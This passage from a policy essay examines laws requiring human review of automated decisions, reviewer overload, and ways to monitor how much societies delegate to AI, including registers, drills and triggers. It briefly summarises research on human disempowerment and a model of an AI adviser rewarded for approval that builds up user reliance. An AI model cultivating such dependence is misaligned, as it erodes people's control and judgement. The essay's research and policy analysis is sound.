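Lawmakers weakened the bill in other ways. They removed a worker's right to sue for damages, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show, and dropped protections for gig workers, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Another article in National Law Review criticizes the act because employees can't claim lost wages under it, though they may be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf.

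The EU's AI Act has a stricter confirmation rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a database. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do great harm.

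### A person must be available on appeal

When a company relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people "the right to obtain human intervention", as well as the right to give their side and contest the decision.

The United Kingdom now lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. These rules, in force since February 2026, come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

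California's privacy rules let companies choose when to involve a person. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that the rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making on employment, housing, education, financial services or healthcare. Companies already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. A company can avoid the rules by having a person review the output before the decision, provided that the reviewer understands it, considers other relevant information and can change the result. Otherwise, people can generally opt out of the automated decision. One exception is for companies that offer a proper human appeal. The rules do not apply to government agencies.

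The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from the same day and covers far more systems, because a system's output only has to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect the outcome. The bill gives people who receive an unfavourable decision an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output".

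This is one of the best definitions of human review in any of these laws, but the right applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would narrow that exception. According to the law firm Seyfarth, where feasible, the reviewer should be independent of the original decision-maker and work without the system's help. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes a presumption in favour of review when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need.

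Some important decisions fall outside the act. It lists public benefits among the areas it covers, but it places its duties on people "doing business in Colorado", and it is arguable whether that includes state agencies. The act also exempts some fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a risk model like the Dutch benefits office's.

Enforcement is weaker still. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general must usually give violators 60 days to fix any problem that can be fixed.

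A federal lawsuit has also put enforcement on hold. The Legal 500 reports that under a court order of April 2026, the attorney general can't act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. The challengers have 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to file that request. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for those rules. The right to a review will therefore probably take effect before anyone can enforce it.

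### A person must be able to stop the system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Article 26 requires an agency using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

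These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply them to benefits, hiring and credit systems from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The Legal 500 notes, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

The power to stop a system doesn't require anyone to look at the woman's case. It is also of little use to an agency that can't do the work without the system, like the imagined one with only 400 caseworkers left.

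| Law | The person's part | Applies from | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decide, with exceptions; then appeal | May 2018 | Data protection authorities and the person affected |
| UK Act of 2025 | Appeal | February 2026 | The data protection regulator and the person affected |
| California privacy rules | Decide, or appeal as one alternative | January 2027 | The state privacy agency and attorney general |
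| Colorado SB 26-189 | Appeal | January 2027 | The attorney general only |
| California SB 947 | Confirm | July 2027 | The labor commissioner and public prosecutors |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Stop or override; confirm biometric matches | December 2027 or August 2028 | National regulators |

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't do the checking the policies assign to them. A good deal of experimental evidence supports him, since reviewers often miss errors and sometimes overrule correct advice.

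His second objection follows from the first. If a system is too unreliable or unfair to use alone, a law that adds a human reviewer makes it acceptable without fixing it. The agency can answer critics by pointing to the reviewer, the supplier can say its product only gives advice, and both can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a commercial risk score before sentencing him. Loomis couldn't examine how the software worked because the company treated it as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores as long as they received written warnings and the score wasn't "determinative". The judge's involvement therefore helped to justify using a score whose calculation neither he nor Loomis could inspect. The court didn't require evidence that judges who see a score can give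 it the right weight.

Green made a similar point about private companies. He said the people who oversee decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases to review and are "on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

He proposes that institutions take over most of the oversight now left to individual reviewers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. To test its oversight, a benefits agency might give its caseworkers old cases with known answers, some with the software's proposal and some without, and publish how many errors they caught.

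A published justification for Robodebt would have had to explain how the department calculated debts, so welfare groups could have pointed out the flaw before the first letter went out. Officials could still have written a misleading justification.

Green's proposal would also take a lot of work. If American federal agencies had put each of their 445 high-impact uses through public review in one year, they would have needed almost two approvals every working day, and few members of the public would have read them.

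### What can be said for mandates

One reply to Green is that a mandate makes somebody responsible. If the law requires an official to decide, the agency can't blame the computer. That matters in court and in parliament even if the official checks the system poorly. But the wrong person may be blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. SB 947 handles this fairly well, because it makes the employer rather than the reviewer prove that the review took place.

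Mandates may also slow the spread of automation by making it more expensive. Suppose software decides a case for 10 cents and a caseworker costs 36 euros an hour. A ten-minute check adds 6 euros per case, which gives the agency a strong reason to automate only where it is clearly worth it. A check of 7.2 seconds adds only 7 cents. A mandate that doesn't specify how thorough the check must be therefore does little to slow automation, because an agency under pressure will tend to choose the quick check.

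The reply I find hardest to dismiss is about the person affected, who needs someone to talk to.

SB 947 requires an employer to name a human contact in the dismissal notice, whereas Robodebt's letters left out the compliance division's telephone number. A contact can report a mistake that no test anticipated, such as a mix-up between two women with the same name. The contact also needs the power to act on it, which the Australian officials who sign aged-care funding decisions don't have. Colorado's definition of review includes that power, but SB 947 doesn't require the contact to have it.

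These replies are reasons for involving a person, which Green doesn't oppose in every case. They don't show that a reviewer catches errors, so they are no reason to skip the tests he asks for.

### When every decision complies but the reviewers are overloaded

All these mandates apply to one decision or one system at a time. Suppose a benefits agency has 20 trained reviewers and a proper review takes half an hour, so they can do 320 reviews in an eight-hour day. Each of the agency's automated systems leads to 40 requests for review a day, enough work for two and a half reviewers. Anyone who checks a single system will find that the agency has eight times the reviewers that system needs.

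Eight systems use up all the reviewers' time. With 16, the agency receives 640 requests a day and has to either cut each review to 15 minutes or let the queue grow by 320 cases a day. The woman on housing benefit still gets a trained reviewer with the authority to change the decision. At some point the reviewer will have too little time to consider the evidence, which would breach a law like Colorado's, but no one is required to measure when that happens.

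Colorado's "commercially reasonable" limit could make this worse by weakening the right to review as people come to need it more. The more decisions a company automates, the more reviews it has to pay for, and the easier it may be to argue that further reviews would cost too much.

Green's proposal has a similar gap. An agency could test its oversight of each new system with the same 20 reviewers and honestly show each time that the oversight works.

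To close this gap, a law would need to limit the number of cases per reviewer, counting cases from all systems together. It would also need to make agencies test reviewers with planted errors and report how often reviewers override a system. An override rate is hard to interpret alone. If reviewers change 0.4% of decisions, the system may be wrong 0.4% of the time and the reviewers may catch every error, or it may be wrong 1% of the time and they may catch only 40% of the errors. Planted errors help distinguish these possibilities.

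None of the six laws in the table contains any of these requirements. The AI Act comes closest to acknowledging the problem, since Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Colorado's attorney general must report to the legislature on enforcement actions in January 2028 and January 2029, but the reports need not cover how often reviewers change a decision. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have developers explain how customers can monitor a system, including with aggregate data where appropriate. That could help a careful company, but it wouldn't limit anyone's caseload.

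Such limits exist elsewhere. In 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some American laboratories were rushing their staff through cervical smear tests and missing cancers. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the next year. Under the federal rules that followed, a screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit counts slides from every laboratory where the screener works, and employers may not treat it as a target. Laboratories must also recheck at least 10% of the cases each screener judged negative, and screeners take regular tests on slides with known diagnoses.

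Benefit cases vary more than slides do. One case might take five minutes and another an afternoon, so a fixed number would be too strict for some offices and too lax for others. A legislature could instead set a minimum average time for each type of case. Either way, an agency that wanted to add a ninth system would have to hire more reviewers first, even if the system had passed every test.

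## Monitoring delegation across many deployments

Aggregate monitoring measures delegation and its effects across many deployments rather than within one. An agency with eight AI systems, for example, can't tell whether a ninth will overload its reviewers unless someone has counted the review work the first eight create. Governments already keep lists of AI systems, but these seldom record which tasks people have stopped doing, and hardly any include an agreed response to a worrying measurement.

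### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they propose measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. For culture, they would compare how much widely consumed content is made mainly by people with how much is made mainly by AI.

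These figures could easily mislead. Statisticians largely value output by what people pay for it, so AI's share of output might stay small even as AI took over most of the work. If software does a job for 100,000 euros that an industry used to pay workers 10 million euros to do, AI would appear to contribute a hundredth of what the workers did, although it does all the same work. A longer tax code may only reflect more lobbying, since legislation was complex long before AI. And a board that approves every proposal from its software still formally makes every decision, so a record of who decided would not show how much the board relies on the software.

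*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), offers a more exact way to describe who decides. It calls a group decisive if its agreement is enough to settle a matter. Moon and Boudreaux would track how many decisive groups exist, how small they can be, and who is in them.

For example, suppose a board of five people decides by majority. Any three members can decide a vote, so there are ten possible deciding groups of three, all of them entirely human. If software takes over two seats, only one of the ten groups is entirely human, but each still includes at least one person. If software takes over a third seat, software can decide votes alone.

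This works well for a board with known voting rules, but less well for a caseworker who confirms 400 proposals a day, because nothing takes effect without her and so she belongs to every decisive group. Moon and Boudreaux cover part of this problem under "agenda control", where AI shapes the options that reach human decision-makers. Measuring agenda control would require knowing which options the software left out.

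A high adoption figure isn't necessarily bad either. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all their code haven't necessarily lost any important power, and it recommends combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as user interviews.

### Indicators for an office

Figures about a single office or sector are easier to collect and act on. Four such figures would show much of what could go wrong at the imagined benefits agency.

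| Indicator | Invented reading | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions finalised without a person | 7,000 of 10,000 a month, or 70% | A person who clicks without looking still counts |
| Override rate | Staff change 30 of 3,000 proposals, or 1% | The system may be good, or the staff careless |
| Time needed to resume by hand | 11 months | The estimate may count staff who have left |
| Dependence on one supplier | 0.46, where 1 is a single supplier | Several suppliers may sell the same model |

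The 11 months assume that the agency can train 100 caseworkers a month to make up its shortage of 1,100.

The supplier figure is a concentration index, which economists use to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. To calculate it, the agency squares each supplier's share of the work and adds the results. If three suppliers handle 60%, 30% and 10% of its automated decisions, the index is

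0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46.

This is also the chance that two decisions picked at random came from the same supplier. Dividing 1 by 0.46 gives about 2.2, so the agency's work is roughly as concentrated as if two suppliers shared it equally, though the agency has contracts with three.

The agency also needs to know whose models its suppliers use. If the second company resells the first one's model, that model handles 90% of the decisions, and the index rises to 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Even a low index doesn't rule out correlated failure, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

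The agency should measure the system's accuracy both before and after staff correct its work. Good reviewers can hide a system's poor accuracy, which Azevedo (2026) calls "masking" in *Minimal Oversight*. In his example, the system is right about 67% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so the finished work is right 90% of the time. A manager who saw only the 90% might decide that the system no longer needed reviewers. The paper is a theoretical preprint tested mainly in simulations, but this point follows from arithmetic alone.

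### The American inventory

The US federal inventory of AI uses is the most detailed of the large government registers, and the Advancing American AI Act requires it. OMB bars agencies from withholding an entry from the public merely to avoid embarrassment. On the inventory form, agencies report who supplied each system and, for high-impact uses in operation, whether there is a fail-safe and a way to appeal.

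The form has no field for how many decisions a system makes, how often staff override it, or how long the agency would need to resume the work by hand. Nobody could calculate a reliable concentration index from the answers either, because most entries for 2025 give no details of how the system was developed, according to Brookings. Some lack an identifier that would let researchers follow a system from year to year. The inventory also leaves out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, whose staff used ChatGPT to review humanities grants.

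Auditors have found gaps in agencies' AI inventories for years. In its review of the 2022 inventories, GAO, Congress's auditor, found that only five of 20 agencies had given full information on every use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration released its first inventory in March 2026, although the requirements date to 2020. Officials couldn't establish why it had published none before, because they lacked records and the responsible staff had changed.

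Some gaps in public records of AI use are lawful. In its March 2026 report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS. Of these, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt as research, so an outsider would see fewer than half.

Unlike most registers, the inventory carries a consequence for failing to meet a standard. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for their high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs completed the safeguards for 90 high-impact systems and took four others out of operation. But the Department of Energy relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The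 Departments of Justice and Homeland Security published no update.

The new labels may have been correct, since one of the Energy Department's two uses was an office assistant from Microsoft. But FedScoop also reports that the health department classified only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, so the threat of termination applied to very few of them.

### Registers in Europe

The United Kingdom asks public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences public decisions or deals directly with the public. In March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* criticised slow progress on transparency. Public bodies had published only 33 records by then, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*.

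The number has since grown, though ministers gave Parliament confusing figures. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, put it at over 70 in July. In November another minister, Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, put it at over 36, perhaps because he was counting fewer organisations. By spring 2026 there were 125, according to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*, which reports that departments had met a target to publish records of all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. The target didn't cover the many public bodies attached to departments.

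These records still don't give a total. When an MP asked how many AI tools central government was using, Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, answered that no single reporting mechanism counts them all. He also said that publishing a record is a policy requirement, not a legal one. The government enforces it through spending controls, under which a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. These controls won't cover a tool that needs no new budget, such as a chatbot the department already pays for.

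The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal, but left publication voluntary. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they were using or trying out. They reported 433 systems, some of which were only experiments. About 5% of the 433 were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half.

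The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. Suppliers must register their products, and public authorities must register the ones they use. Private companies don't have to register the ones they use, so a lending model could appear once, under its supplier's name, even if 50 banks used it. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The main high-risk rules don't apply yet, so nobody can judge how well the database works.

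Schneier points to Canada as a more rigorous model because it keeps a register and also requires published assessments that score the risks of systems that make administrative decisions. However, each assessment covers only one system.

Financial regulators come closer to aggregate monitoring. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks and insurers must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and submit it to their regulator. European authorities combined these registers to identify 19 suppliers as critical in 2025, which no bank could have done by reviewing its own contracts. The authorities could then supervise those suppliers directly.

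### Incident reports and developers' data

Incident reports record harm that has happened or nearly happened. The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office, which must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

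Such reports have proved useful in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other staff about mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator generally doesn't punish people for unintentional violations they report promptly, so they have a reason to disclose errors that nobody else saw.

An incident is reported only if somebody notices it and thinks it serious. When hundreds of systems each send a couple of wrong demands a month, no single demand is likely to be judged serious, even if together they affect many people. No law treats the retirement of the last caseworker who can calculate a benefit by hand as an incident.

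Developers could see some of this from the other side, because they know how customers use their models. In September 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface followed patterns of automation, in which the user hands over a task rather than working on it with the model. The figure covers one company's customers. It also can't show what happened next, for instance whether an employee checked the result, a limit it shares with the study of Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?*

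AI companies could report on their own delegation too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes asking staff how AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, such as which research to prioritise or whether to deploy a model, and how closely people oversee it. Because the answers would be self-reported, they would be most useful if outsiders could compare them with records of a few real decisions.

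### Approvals that count what is already there

For about half a century, environmental law has dealt with small harms that add up. American rules from 1978 required federal agencies to consider a project's cumulative impact, which could come from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions over time, no matter who carried out the other actions.

Suppose a company wants to build on two hectares of wetland. Under 1997 guidance from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, the reviewing agency first identifies what the project might harm, such as a population of birds, and over what area and period. It lists the other past, present and foreseeable projects that affect the same birds, then establishes how the birds are doing and how much more loss they can withstand. The agency adds the effect of building on the two hectares only after these steps, then considers changes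 to the plan and arranges to monitor the result.

Agencies and developers have often assessed cumulative effects badly. Cooper and Sheate examined 50 British environmental statements in 2002 and found that only about half mentioned cumulative effects, and fewer than one in five discussed them. Another weakness of the American law is that it makes an agency study the consequences of a project but doesn't forbid a harmful one, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1989.

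Projects approved separately can cause harm together when nothing limits their total, as happened in Canada. British Columbia had approved thousands of wells, roads and logging sites, one at a time, on the traditional territory of the Blueberry River First Nations. By 2018, 85% of the area lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. In 2021, the province's Supreme Court ruled that the combined effect had breached a treaty protecting the community's right to hunt, fish and trap there. The court gave the province six months to negotiate, after which the province could no longer authorise work that added to the breach. A 2023 agreement capped new disturbance from oil and gas at 750 hectares a year.

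The United States has moved the other way. In February 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations and told agencies that the underlying law requires them to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects and doesn't use the term "cumulative effects". In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that an agency approving an 88-mile railway in Utah didn't have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage, because those were separate projects. Supporters of the change had reason to complain about delay, since the council had found that full environmental statements took four and a half years on average. The study of cumulative effects accounted for only part of that time.

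#### What an equivalent would ask

An AI version could be much quicker if it covered only a few shared resources. For the tribunal that could keep up with appeals from 11 systems but not 12, the approval file for the twelfth would have to state how many appeals the tribunal already received and how many the new system would add. The agency would see that the total exceeded the tribunal's capacity and could pay for more hearings, improve an older system so that fewer people appealed, or wait.

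It would have to make similar calculations for trained staff, reviewers' time and dependence on suppliers. These calculations require agencies to share figures, since several may send appeals to the same tribunal, but they don't require a theory of how civilisation might lose control. A limit on the total could also be unfair, because the first 11 systems would use up the capacity even if the twelfth were the most valuable.

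A developer can't do the whole assessment, because it doesn't know what its competitors' customers have automated. It could report which critical services use its models and roughly how many decisions the models handle. It could also estimate what would happen if it withdrew or updated a model for all those services on the same day. A regulator could then combine the reports from several developers.

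### Testing for effects on society

Some researchers want tests before release to cover more than a model's capabilities. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 that evaluators also study how people behave when they use a system and how it affects institutions once it is widely used. They found that most existing evaluations covered only capabilities. Moon and Boudreaux similarly call for tests of whether an AI system reduces the number of people who can decide a matter or changes which options reach them.

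EU law already takes account of a model's reach. When the European Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, one criterion is its impact on the market, which the law presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users. A widely used model could therefore face stricter duties than an equally capable one that few companies had adopted. But those duties mostly concern dangers from the model itself, and regulators can't tell from reach alone whether users could manage without it.

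Tests before release can't measure reliance that develops later. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI adviser whose user follows a growing share of its advice. As an example with invented numbers in Oberman's equation, suppose she follows 10% of the advice at first, and each month starts following it on 5% of the decisions she was still making herself. After a year she follows about 51%, though a test on the first day would have recorded 10%.

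Oberman proves that, in his model, a limit on influence that is certified only once, at deployment, doesn't account for how long the relationship lasts. In one of his examples, an adviser rewarded for approval has no reason to build up reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out, for instance, people who use advice to form their own plan, so it can't predict how fast real users become dependent.

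A developer or agency could learn more from a staged release. It could give a system to some randomly chosen offices and, after a year, test whether their staff handle cases without it as well as staff elsewhere do. This should reveal deskilling, but it could miss problems that appear only once enough offices use the system. For example, a tribunal that can handle the appeals when a twentieth of the offices use it may not be able to when all of them do.

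### What a bad figure should set off

Officials can improve any of these figures without improving anything else. An agency could reduce the share of decisions finalised without a person by hiring somebody to click "confirm", or raise its override rate by having staff change the wording of letters. It helps to collect figures that are hard to fake together. If a test mixes planted errors with correct proposals, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will miss the errors, and one who rejects proposals at random will do badly on the correct ones. Auditors would still have to choose the test cases, and staff would have to be able to report problems without being punished for a poor score.

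Nobody knows how much delegation is too much for a whole society, and Kulveit and colleagues list this as a question for future research. The limit is easier to find for a single organization. An agency that must by law pay benefits every month, but would need 11 months to resume paying them by hand, has already delegated more than it can safely take back.

Even an accurate register doesn't stop anybody from deploying another system. A government could agree in advance on levels of delegation that each trigger a particular compulsory response. American banking law has worked this way since 1991, which leaves regulators less room to wait in the hope that a failing bank will recover. As a bank's capital falls through set levels, they must restrict its growth and payments to shareholders, and below the lowest level they must normally close it within 90 days.

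A trigger can come too late if it is based on the wrong measure. GAO concluded in 2011 that the banking rules had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after the financial crisis, partly because capital falls only after a bank is in trouble. For the benefits agency, a backlog of wrong payments would be a similarly late sign, while a drop in the number of people who can still work out a payment by hand would be an earlier one.

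Suppose the agency may not add another AI system unless it could resume the work by hand within 30 days. It could rehire 1,000 people, which would cancel much of the saving from automation. It could instead plan to keep paying everyone last month's amount during a failure, so staff would only have to handle new claims and changes in circumstances. If those make up a fifth of the work, the agency would need 300 caseworkers instead of 1,500, and it already has 400. Some people would receive the wrong amount for a few weeks, but nearly everyone could still pay their rent.

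The agency should test this plan by switching the systems off. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and a drill is the most direct way to do that. For a week, staff would work out new claims without the software, which would keep running in the background in case they fell too far behind. The agency would record how many cases they finished and how many they got right. It would have to switch off all the systems from the same supplier at once, because 50 people can always cover for one system.

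Drills cost money and may make some claimants wait longer. Managers might also pick a quiet week or bring back retired staff to help. An outside auditor could make this harder by choosing the date and giving little notice.

A central record of what a country has automated, which companies supply the systems and which offices can't manage without them would help an attacker choose a target. It would also show a government with authoritarian aims where few officials remained who could refuse an order. One safeguard is to leave the detailed records with separate auditors and give a statistics office only the figures it needs for national totals. Laws in many countries already forbid statistics offices to pass on data about individual companies for other purposes. A parliament could see the totals and the results of failed drills without seeing the detailed records, but it would have to trust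 the auditors who hold them.
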